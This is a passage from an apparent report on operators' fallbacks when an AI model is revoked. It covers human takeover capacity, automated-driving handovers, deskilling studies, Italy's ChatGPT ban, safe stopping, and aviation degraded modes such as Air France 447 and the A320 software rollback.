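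The old rules can also become inadequate even if nothing is wrong with them. After adopting AI, a warehouse might run its robots faster and closer together than the old controller could manage, which would put the warehouse outside that controller's recoverable region. Under the coverage rule in F3269, the operator would have to improve the old controller or keep the robots within the limits it can handle. Nesti and colleagues checked their region for changes of 5% in the pendulum's properties, but a business reorganised around an AI model may have changed by much more.

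## Human takeover and safe stopping

Handing a revoked model's work to people is easy to write into a plan because it needs no second supplier or new software. But it works only if the operator has enough people, they have enough time to take over, and they still know how to do the job. A call centre may have excellent staff but only a tenth of the number it needs, and a competent driver may have too few seconds to take control of the car.

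### Enough people

Suppose that a company deals with 10,000 customer cases a day. An AI model handles 9,000 of them, and staff handle the other 1,000 at six minutes each. The staff's share takes 100 hours a day, so the company employs about 13 people who each spend 7.5 hours on cases. If the company loses the model and people have to do its share as well, the number of extra staff is

$$\frac{9{,}000 \times 6 \text{ minutes}}{7.5 \times 60 \text{ minutes}} = 120$$

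That is nine new people for every one already there. The ratio depends only on the share of cases the company has automated, not on how long each case takes. If AI does a fraction $a$ of the cases, a full takeover needs $1/(1-a)$ times the existing staff. With half the cases automated, the company needs twice as many people, with 90% ten times as many, and with 99% a hundred times as many. A takeover plan that made sense when AI handled a third of the cases can therefore become useless as the company automates more of them.

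The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that nobody is ill or on holiday, cases arrive evenly through the day, and newcomers work as fast as experienced staff. If newcomers need ten minutes per case, the company has to find 200 people.

If each of the 13 works two hours of overtime a day, they clear only 260 more cases, about 3% of the gap. Temporary workers need training and access to the company's systems, and when a widely used model becomes unavailable, other companies will be trying to hire from the same agencies. If the company hires nobody, the backlog grows by 9,000 cases a day. Over 18 days, the length of Fable 5's suspension, it would reach 162,000 cases, or 162 days' work for the existing staff.

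Reducing the work people have to take over is more realistic. If a substitute model can do 80% of the lost model's cases, 1,800 a day remain, and the company needs 24 extra staff. The company can also decide which cases can wait. If 5% of all cases are urgent, that is 500 a day, and the 13 people can handle them in half their time. But if the lost model did the sorting, staff would have to open all 10,000 cases to find the urgent ones, so the company needs a simpler way to mark them, such as a tick box on the customer's form.

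### Enough time

Researchers have measured takeover times in cars that drive themselves for part of a journey. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average of just under three seconds between the car's request to take over and the driver's response. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or looking away from the road, and responded faster if the situation was urgent or they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment.

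People take longer to resume control when there is no emergency, and their times vary more. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when they felt ready. The quickest needed about two seconds and the slowest almost 26. Drivers also need time to steady their steering after they take the wheel. In *Transition to Manual*, an experiment by Merat and colleagues (2014), this took 35 to 40 seconds.

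The international rule for automated lane keeping, UN Regulation 157, allows for some of this delay. It covers systems that, in the description of the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, perform the driving task instead of the driver on motorway-type roads. An amended version, the 01 series in UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), entered into force on 4 January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) summarises the changes, which raised the top speed to 130 kilometres an hour and added provisions on lane changes and on how the car should stop by itself. The handover works as follows:

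1. The system recognises that it will need the driver and issues a transition demand, a request to take over. Any built-in screen that the driver was using for something else switches off, as UNECE explains, so that a film does not compete with the warning.
2. The car keeps driving. If the driver does not react, the warning becomes more insistent within four seconds.
3. If the driver still has not taken over, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, at the earliest ten seconds after the request. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

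After a severe fault, the car may skip the wait and start the manoeuvre at once.

Most drivers in these studies can take the wheel within ten seconds, but the slowest need longer, and nobody's steering settles in that time. Something has to keep steering the car during those ten seconds and while it brakes to a stop. At 130 kilometres an hour, the car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds, and braking at the normal limit takes another nine seconds and 160 metres, or 19 seconds and about half a kilometre in total.

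A driving model may still be able to stop the car after a sensor fault, but not after a revocation that cuts the model off instantly. The operator therefore needs either a separate controller that can stop the car, like the recovery functions in aircraft, or a way to delay the cutoff until each car has parked. A delay will often be possible. The caller on 12 June gave Anthropic 90 minutes, which is enough time for most cars to finish a journey.

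Office work rarely involves such short deadlines, but people need longer to understand what they are taking over. If an agent has spent three weeks negotiating with a supplier, the employee who takes over may need a day to read the correspondence. After a revocation, nobody can ask the model why it made an offer or what it planned to do next. An operator can shorten the handover by having the agent maintain a plain, current summary of each case, including promises and deadlines, and by storing it where staff can still read it after the model is revoked.

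People may also lack permission to act. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other AI-equipped machines, notes that human intervention gives little protection when operators lack the information, time or authority to intervene effectively. A clerk who takes over refunds needs the list of customers, but also a login and a spending limit.

### Bainbridge's argument about lost practice

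The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument about skill in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers automate a job partly because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks the designers could not automate. Those tasks usually include taking over when the automation fails.

Between failures, the operator mostly watches. Manual skills fade without use, and people are slower to recall knowledge they seldom need, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may no longer be good at controlling the system manually. Yet when the automation hands over control, something has probably gone wrong, and the operator needs more skill than usual, as the pilots of Air France 447 did in 2009. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned by running them manually, which their successors would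 never have done. If she is right, the most reliable automation needs the most spending on training, because its operators are the least prepared to take over.

In Bainbridge's case, a person takes over a process that is already going wrong. Taking over after an order like the one in June is easier in that respect, because staff get the ordinary cases the model was handling well that morning and need only ordinary skill. This advantage disappears if the operator withdrew the model for a defect, because staff then have to check its past work as well as do the new work.

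People also regain a lost skill faster than they first acquired it. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, accept this long-established finding but argue that relearning still takes time, which a person who must take over immediately does not have. They distinguish attention, which can recover within a session, from underlying competence, which fades and returns over weeks or years. On that view, relearning would help a pilot or surgeon little, while a claims handler might recover much of the lost speed during an 18-day revocation. Margondai and colleagues present a theory without new measurements and describe the evidence behind it as "convergent rather than conclusive".

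### Colonoscopy without the AI

The most widely discussed measurement of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspected growths on the screen while the doctor looks. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date of the examination. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

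The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced (226 of 795) and in 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI.

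The study was observational, however, and the centres' workload changed along with their use of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told Science Media Centre España that this heavier workload could have lowered detection by itself. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall in detection after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent looking, which might have shown whether the doctors were rushing.

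The examinations with AI make the result harder to interpret. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the 28.4% from before the centres introduced AI, although chance could explain that difference. A loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for would produce this pattern, but so would a busier clinic or patients with fewer adenomas. The centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, as often happens after an unusually good period. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination as before.

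*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such deskilling only in this study. A later trial in Norway, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find deskilling. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again, and counted the examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

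| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues think the difference in study design may explain why. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors' habit of relying on AI might fade once they stop using it.

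The Norwegian design is closer to a revocation, so its result is more relevant to an operator, but that result is less reassuring than it looks. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Those doctors had gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. That phase also lasted for months, so a brief early dip could disappear in the average, and the first days after a revocation are when an operator most needs to know how its staff will perform.

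### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy carried out something close to a national revocation in 2023. ChatGPT was unavailable there from 31 March to 28 April after the country's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data. To see how software developers managed without it, two groups of economists compared public GitHub activity in Italy with activity in nearby countries, and they reached conflicting results.

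*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared four working days before the ban with four after it began. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 users for 16 weeks, including the whole ban, and counted new projects, saved changes to code and pull requests.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
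| Comparison countries | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| All developers | No clear change in output | 6.4% fall |
| Less experienced | About 10% more likely to be active for the first two days | 15.2% fall |
| More experienced | Little change, but they closed fewer reported issues | No clear change |

The two studies disagree about less experienced developers. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been slowing them down. They cite a test in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong, and beginners are the least likely to notice. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that beginners depended on ChatGPT and lacked the knowledge to keep up without it. Those developers had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned.

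The studies' different definitions of a beginner may explain more of the conflict than the different periods they covered. Kreitmeir and Raschky counted everyone whose account dated from 2017 or later, about half their sample, while Bonabi and colleagues counted only the quarter with the newest accounts. People with five years of experience might cope well while those with one year struggle. One study covered days and the other weeks, but this does not resolve the conflict, because Bonabi and colleagues found much the same overall fall in the first week alone. The rise in Kreitmeir and Raschky's study was also only marginally significant on their main measure of output, and it shrank after two days.

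*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper, covered about 8,000 professional users and reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% for two working days before recovering. The clear fall was in releases, the finished versions of software that developers publish. The total number of recorded GitHub events showed no systematic change. The 50% figure is a poor basis for planning because the later version, which replaced this one, used more than 36,000 users and had a very different main result.

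Both studies probably understate the effect of a complete loss of AI, because GitHub Copilot stayed available throughout and searches for software that could bypass the block jumped within days. The studies disagree about whether developers could also switch to another chatbot. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard remained accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues provide stronger evidence by giving later European launch dates for both, July 2023 for Bard and May 2024 for Claude.

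The ban affected financial analysis as well as software work. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *The impact of generative AI on information processing* that Italian financial analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts who covered the same companies.

Both studies found that experienced developers' output held steady on most measures, which is encouraging for anyone planning a human takeover. But ChatGPT was only four months old when Italy lost access to it. Every developer in the data, including the beginners, had learned to program without it or had used it only briefly, and the model they lost was far weaker than those of 2026. Studies of the ban therefore could not test Bainbridge's warning about people who have never done the job unaided. An operator can at least count how many of its staff once did the work without AI, and how many of them leave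 each year.

### When stopping is safe

If too few people can take over, or none can do it in time, the operator can stop the service. Stopping is also a fallback that needs to be designed and can fail. It works only if the system reaches a safe state and can stay there until someone restarts it.

A parked car can wait for 18 days if necessary, because its brakes hold without power. A paused batch job, such as a program that sorts a company's archive overnight, can also wait, provided that it stops between records. If it stops while moving a record, that record may exist in two places or in neither. Programmers prevent this by grouping changes so that either all take effect or none do. They also save the program's position so that it can continue later.

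A pause that starts out harmless becomes harmful if it lasts too long. For example, a payroll job that stops on Monday causes no trouble until payday. An operator that lists "stop" as a fallback should therefore write down how long each service can stay stopped and what happens after that.

For some machines, stopping is itself dangerous. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives the examples of a robot that is balancing, carrying a load or in physical contact with a person. Suppose a care robot loses its model while lifting a patient out of bed. If it cuts power to its motors, the patient may fall, and if it freezes, it leaves the patient hanging. It needs to lower the patient back onto the bed and then stop, which the survey would call a minimum-risk transition. The robot has to do this without the model, so engineers must build and test the sequence in advance.

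A ventilator has to be fail-operational because it has no safe stop while a patient depends on it to breathe. An AI model that adjusts its settings can be fail-safe. If the model is lost, the ventilator should keep delivering breaths at settings a clinician has approved, and an alarm should call staff. If the ventilator itself fails, someone has to pump air by hand until a replacement arrives.

The operator can often make a stop safer by starting it early. A service that has 90 minutes' notice can refuse new tasks and finish the ones it has begun. A robot would put down what it is carrying, and an agent would complete or cancel a payment. An operator that expects no notice has to keep tasks short, or divide them into small steps, so that an abrupt stop leaves little unfinished.

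Stopping can also endanger people outside the system. A driverless car that halts in a junction may keep its passenger safe but block an ambulance. If hundreds of cars use the same fallback at once, they can block traffic across a city.

### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation in San Francisco contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 homes and businesses and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions with their hazard lights on and held up traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

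Waymo explained the cause in a post on 23 December. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. However, the power cut caused a spike in requests that staff could not answer quickly enough, and some cars waited in the road.

Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose 20 staff each answer a request in 30 seconds, so together they handle 40 a minute. On a normal day, 20 requests arrive each minute and nobody waits long. If a power cut raises that to 100 a minute, the queue grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait 15 minutes. Even if power then returns and requests fall back to normal, staff need another half hour to clear the queue.

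These figures are invented, but they show why a team that copes easily on an average day can fail within minutes. Doubling the staff would not be enough, since 40 people could answer only 80 requests a minute, but cutting requests by 60% would prevent the queue. Waymo also chose to reduce requests. It said it had introduced the confirmation checks early on as a precaution, and would give cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

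During the power cut, the cars' own driving software kept working and only the human confirmations ran short. A revocation could be much worse, because it would reach every car in the fleet at once, and cars without their driving model could not manage with fewer requests for human help. If 1,000 such cars each needed three minutes of remote guidance to reach a parking place, the 20 staff in the example would take two and a half hours to move them all. Until then, most of the cars would stand wherever they had stopped. To avoid this, each car needs an onboard controller that can find a safe place and park without the revoked model or a person's help. In San Francisco, Waymo eventually directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in groups, which was possible only because the cars could still drive.

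## What aviation shows about degraded modes

An airliner cannot stop in mid-air, so its designers must decide in advance how it will fly after it loses part of its control system. Investigators have published detailed accounts of cases where those plans failed. In a close parallel to a model revocation, regulators in November 2025 withdrew the current version of a flight-control program from thousands of Airbus aircraft, and most were flying on an older version within days.

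### Normal, alternate and direct law

In a modern Airbus, the pilot's sidestick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. A control law is the set of rules that translates stick movements into aircraft movements. *Flight Control Laws* lists seven such computers on the A320: two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), three spoiler elevator computers (SECs) and two flight augmentation computers (FACs). One working computer is enough to control the aircraft in the most basic law, and a mechanical backup gives limited control if none of them work.

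The most important difference between the laws concerns stalling. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle of attack (the angle at which it meets the air) is too steep.

| Law | What triggers it | Automatic protection | What the pilot sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | The required computers and sensors work | Limits on angle of attack, pitch, bank, speed and g-forces | Green marks at the limits on the main display |
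| Alternate | Failures such as the loss of two of the three air data sources or of both FACs | The g-force limit usually remains, but stall protection is gone and only a warning is left | An "ALTN LAW" alert, and amber crosses instead of green marks |
| Direct | Further failures, or in many cases lowering the landing gear while in alternate law | None, only warnings | A "DIRECT LAW" alert and an instruction to trim the aircraft by hand |

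Mundane faults can trigger a degraded mode. Airbus' *Digest of available enhancements* (2026) warns that water leaking from a rear galley or toilet can freeze around the cables that move the horizontal stabiliser, jam it and put the aircraft into alternate law.

Boeing's fly-by-wire aircraft have a similar series of modes, called normal, secondary and direct, but Airways notes that their pilots can push past the limits even in normal mode. On an Airbus, a pilot who holds the stick fully back will not stall the aircraft in normal law but can stall it in alternate law.

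Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) credits the protections with helping to cut the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents by 90% compared with aircraft that lack fly-by-wire. Newer aircraft are also better in other ways, which may explain part of the reduction. But the protections also mean that pilots spend nearly all their time in an aircraft that corrects a mistake it would not correct in alternate law.

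### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest and left two copilots at the controls. Ice crystals then probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, gives the timing of events to the second.

At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The speed on the left display dropped from about 275 knots to 60, and the control law changed from normal to alternate. The copilot who was flying moved the stick far from side to side and pulled back, which raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. At 2:10:16 the other copilot said they had lost the speeds, and then "alternate law protections". The crew had therefore noticed both the fault and the change of mode within about 11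 seconds.

The left speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. By the time it recovered, the aircraft was climbing and had lost about 50 knots. At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously, and the pilot kept pulling back. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then fell. When the captain returned, less than a minute later, it was descending at about 10,000 feet a minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees.

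At that point the recorded speeds became invalid and the stall warning stopped, having sounded for 54 seconds. Shortly afterwards the pilot pushed the nose down, which was the right response to a stall. The speeds became valid again and the warning came back on, so the correct action appeared to cause the alarm. The recording ends at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

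Alternate law worked as designed. The computers could no longer rely on the speed data, so they dropped the protections and carried out the pilot's commands. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the bureau's conclusion that the crew made "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path".

The crew had some training for this. All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the 2008–2009 training season, the copilot who was flying only four months earlier. Both copilots had also flown in alternate law in one session of their first Airbus course, about five years earlier for one and more than ten for the other. But the investigators found that neither had practised manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude, where the margin between normal flight and a stall is much smaller. A training record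 could therefore list the degraded mode as covered even though the copilots had never practised it in the conditions they faced.

### AirAsia 8501

Five years later, on 28 December 2014, the crew of AirAsia flight 8501 caused their A320 to go into alternate law. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee published its final report on the flight in December 2015. The aircraft was flying from Surabaya to Singapore when a cracked solder joint produced repeated warnings about the rudder travel limiter, which restricts how far the rudder can move at high speed. The fault was not dangerous in itself. The crew followed the printed procedure for the first three warnings. After the fourth, the flight recorder showed a pattern consistent with someone cutting power to the flight augmentation computers (FACs) at their circuit breakers.

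With both flight augmentation computers off, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected and the aircraft switched to alternate law. The rudder moved about two degrees and the aircraft rolled left. For nine seconds neither pilot used the stick, and the bank reached 54 degrees. The copilot then pulled back. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and fell into the Java Sea, killing all 162 people on board.

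The committee reported that the pilots had not trained on the A320 in recovering from such an upset. Airbus' training manual treated that training as unnecessary because the aircraft's control laws would prevent an upset. This was reasonable as long as normal law stayed on, but pilots would need the training if it was lost.

Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* describes a later change to the procedure for the same warning. The old procedure was to reset the two FACs one after the other. The new version adds the line "IF UNSUCCESSFUL" between the steps, so that crews are less likely to reset both at once and lose normal law.

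### Modes that pilots rarely meet

In both accidents the degraded mode worked as designed, and the crew lost control of an aircraft that could still fly. Pilots have few chances to learn such modes from experience. On newer or upgraded aircraft, for example, a backup can estimate airspeed from the angle of attack, the aircraft's weight and the load on the wings. Airbus reports that this function activates more than once a day across the fleet, and that 31% of A320-family aircraft have it. NPR's *Airbus calls for 'immediate' software upgrade to A320 aircraft* (2025) puts the family's total at more than 9,000, so roughly 2,800 have the function. If it activated twice a day, an average aircraft would need it about once in four years, and each pilot would encounter it less often because several crews share each aircraft.

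Airbus has since changed what happens when sensors fail. On the original design, the autopilot disconnects if fewer than two independent and consistent speed sources remain. Airbus says that on an upgraded aircraft it can stay engaged with one source, or with only the estimated speed. With no speed data at all, it can still hold the aircraft level and on its heading if the flaps and landing gear are up. This gives the crew time to understand the fault before taking over. Airbus has also made the stall warning sound at any speed, and has developed a limit on how far a pilot can raise the nose in alternate law.

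These changes reach the fleet slowly. By February 2026, nearly 17 years after Air France 447, only 20% of A320-family aircraft and no A330s had the nose-up limit.

An operator of AI systems can create the same problem. Suppose that the primary model always refuses to approve an invoice when the bank details have changed. After a year, staff may stop checking bank details themselves. If a weaker substitute takes over and approves such invoices, it may be working as documented, but staff are still relying on a check that no longer happens. They need to know which checks they must now do themselves, and to have done them recently. A notice that the model has changed would not be enough, since the Air France crew had read out the equivalent notice.

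### The withdrawal of the A320's software

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped. According to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the autopilot corrected this after four or five seconds. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These figures come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, reposted as *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026).

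Airbus traced the problem to its ELACs, which control pitch and roll. *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025), which Airbus sent to airlines on 28 November, reported that one type of ELAC running software version L104 was vulnerable to solar flares. In the worst case, the elevators could move by themselves and overload the aircraft's structure. Airbus told airlines to go back to version L103+ before the next flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made this compulsory the same day, but airlines could still fly an aircraft up to three times without passengers to get it to where engineers could do the work.

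The order affected about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the global A320 fleet, according to Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025). Engineers loaded the old software on most of them, but some older aircraft needed a hardware change, ch-aviation (2025) reported. If engineers could not load software on the aircraft, Airbus instructed them to replace both ELACs with units that already contained L103+.

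Wizz Air had fixed its affected aircraft by the next morning, and IndiGo had fixed nearly all of its 200 or so without cancelling a flight. Avianca expected ten days of serious disruption and stopped selling tickets until 8 December. Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported that, within days, Airbus counted fewer than 100 aircraft still to be fixed.

Some airlines first had to find out which aircraft the order covered, since it applied only to certain combinations of software, wingtips and other equipment. American Airlines initially estimated 340 aircraft, then lowered that to 209 after Airbus clarified the list. United first told NPR that none of its aircraft were affected, and later that six were. An AI operator would have a harder search if its software vendors used a revoked model without telling the operator.

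EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the agency's emergency order on 8 July 2026. It keeps the ban on L104 for the affected aircraft and identifies the banned units by part number. Airlines may now also install any later version that Airbus has approved for the aircraft and that is not on the banned list. The emergency order had named only L103+, so airlines can now move forward to a newer version as well as back to the old one.

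### Why the return took hours

Airlines could go back to L103+ quickly because it was already certified and still supported. Maintenance manuals contained the steps for installing it, and suppliers had units with it in stock. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates three hours of work for each aircraft, or $255 in labour. About 550 American aircraft might need the work, for a total of $140,250. At the same rate, 6,000 aircraft would take 18,000 hours, which is manageable when hundreds of maintenance teams work at once.

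The older version also had to be free of other known defects. Airbus found that no earlier software for this type of ELAC had the solar-flare problem, but EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2022-0028* (2022) had already banned L98 to L103 on the newer A320neo models. Simulations had shown that if several speed probes gave the same wrong reading, those versions could make the aircraft hard to control just after take-off. L103+ corrected this, and EASA had given airlines nine months to install it. An operator choosing an older AI model likewise has to check it for every known defect, including those that led people to replace it.

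Going back made the aircraft safer in normal mode but less safe in degraded modes. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) had promoted L104 as a safety improvement. L104 introduced the nose-up limit in alternate law and kept the flight protections working, though less effectively, after both FACs failed. These features address problems in the Air France 447 and AirAsia 8501 accidents. Aircraft that returned to L103+ would have lost them. The trade was still sensible, because the solar-flare fault could occur in normal flight, while the lost features matter only after something else has failed.

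Airbus and the regulators also acted before anyone had fully explained the event. The BEA's notice says that the drop probably happened while one ELAC was handing control to the other. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that experts disagree about whether solar radiation or the handover was the root cause. A rollback can fix a fault that nobody fully understands if the new version introduced it, and EASA describes the problem as a susceptibility that a software update introduced. But if the handover was to blame and the older version handles it the same way, the rollback would have helped less.

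### How far the comparison with AI models holds

The A320 case most resembles OpenAI's return to an earlier GPT-4o in April 2025. In both cases the maker found a fault in a new version, and the previous version was recent, familiar and free of that fault. Customers of Fable 5 in June 2026 were in a weaker position because they had no order naming an approved replacement and no technical description of the defect to check a replacement against.

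Another difference is that an airline can keep L103+ in its own stores, where Airbus cannot switch it off remotely. Only AI operators with a local copy of an open-weight model are in a similar position.

Certification is the hardest part to copy. The ELAC has a narrow job, so engineers can write down what it should do with each input and test whether it does. For open-ended work, operators can only test an older model on their own cases, and passing those tests is much weaker evidence than a certificate for flight-control software.

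The airlines also made the change while the aircraft were parked, whereas an AI agent may be halfway through a task when its model is revoked. Even for this small step back, the 2026 directive requires airlines to amend the flight manuals of the affected aircraft within seven days. A change of language model usually alters far more of what users see.

### Minimum equipment lists

Airlines often have to decide whether an aircraft may take off with something broken. They settle this in advance with a minimum equipment list. The manufacturer proposes a master list for each type of aircraft, and the aviation authority approves it. Each airline then writes its own list, which may be stricter but not more lenient.

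An entry gives the number of units on the aircraft, the number that must work at departure, and any restrictions, such as a lower maximum altitude or an extra check by the crew. It also sets a deadline for repair. In the American system there are four categories:

- Category A items have their own deadline, written in the entry.
- Category B items allow three days.
- Category C items allow ten days.
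- Category D items allow 120 days.

If an item affects airworthiness and is not on the list, it has to work. The list applies to departures. Once the aircraft is flying, the crew follows the procedures for failures in flight.

Entries can change when another part of the aircraft turns out to be less reliable than people thought. In June 2021, before L103+ was available, EASA required the airspeed reading on the A320neo's standby instrument to work at departure. The instrument had not changed, but pilots needed it to notice false readings from the main probes during take-off. The 2022 directive removed this requirement once an aircraft had the new software.

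An AI operator could write entries in the same form. One entry might allow a customer-service system to run on a named older model for ten days, provided that staff approve every refund over £50 and check every reply to a complaint. In June 2026, the ten days would have run out eight days before Fable 5 returned. Someone would then have had to decide whether the weaker arrangement was still acceptable, instead of letting it become permanent unnoticed.

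Two faults that the lists allow individually may be dangerous together, so crews have to consider how they interact. The repair deadline starts only when somebody records the item as broken. The AirAsia aircraft's maintenance records contained 23 reports of trouble with the rudder travel limiter in the year before the accident. A fault that disappears after a reset can return many times without anyone treating it as one lasting defect, and an AI model's occasional failures could escape notice in the same way.

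### The FAA's rule on latent failures

A minimum equipment list cannot help with a latent failure, because nobody knows the item is broken. In August 2024 the FAA published a final rule, *System Safety Assessments*, that tightened its requirements for latent failures in large airliners. Under the rule, a latent failure is significant if it would produce a hazardous or catastrophic result when combined with one or more other failures or events.

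The designer first has to eliminate each significant latent failure as far as practical, for example by adding a monitor that reveals it at once. If that is not practical, the designer has to shorten the time the fault can stay hidden, usually by scheduling inspections. If safety depends on an inspection, that inspection becomes a mandatory part of the aircraft's maintenance.

The rule is strictest where two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight. The designer then has to show three things:

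1. Adding another layer of protection would be impractical.
2. If the hidden failure has already happened, the chance that a further failure will cause the catastrophe is still remote, which the FAA's guidance puts at about one in 100,000 per flight hour or less.
3. The combined probability of the hidden failures that could contribute is no more than one in 1,000.

The second condition limits how often the aircraft needs its standby, and the third limits how likely the standby is to be broken at that moment. A designer therefore cannot use a reliable primary to justify neglecting the backup. Meeting both limits may not be enough, because the overall risk of a catastrophe must also stay below about one in a billion per flight hour.

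The rule applies to new designs and some modifications, so it did not require airlines to rebuild existing fleets. Few AI services could cause a catastrophe in the FAA's sense, and it would be unreasonable to demand one in 1,000 of a chatbot's backup. The order of the steps is easier to apply to AI services. An expired password for a second supplier is a latent failure that an automatic daily login would reveal, so the operator has no reason to leave it until the quarterly test.

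Probabilities are less useful for design mistakes. FlightGlobal describes an A320 training flight in Estonia in 2018 on which the SECs had already taken over the elevators from the ELACs. The aircraft bounced slightly on landing. One half of each SEC then calculated commands for flight while the other half calculated commands for the ground, and both SECs lost control of the elevators. The nose would not rise when the aircraft accelerated for take-off. All seven people on board survived. Both SECs had the same flaw in their logic, so there was no worn part for an inspection to find. Aviation deals with such flaws mainly by setting high assurance levels for critical components.

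### Guidance on machine learning

EASA's main guidance on machine learning is a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. It covers systems that assist a person or work in a team with one, but not systems that act without human supervision. Under this guidance, developers should consider what risk remains after they have tested the model and made its behaviour explainable, and add another layer of protection if that risk is too high. One suggested method is to monitor the model's output in real time, stop using the model when the output is bad, and recover through a traditional backup system. This resembles the design in ASTM F3269, which has a safety monitor and a recovery function.

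A developer with strong enough evidence about the model may therefore not need a separate backup to deal with bad output, but that evidence would not help if a regulator withdrew the model. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on formal rules based on this work.

The FAA has gone less far. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles and plans but no detailed requirements for backup functions. It recommends starting with lower-risk uses and separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. Engineers can return to an earlier version of a fixed model by storing, testing and reinstalling it, as they did with L103+. If a model changes in service, they need to save and test copies along the way to have a known version to restore.

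## What process control shows about degraded modes

Oil refineries and chemical plants run continuously for months or years, and their engineers expect the most capable controller to fail or need switching off during production. They arrange the controls in layers, so that losing the top layer makes the plant less efficient but leaves it stable. This works less well when people have to take over the lower layers too, as two refinery accidents show.

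### The layers of a plant

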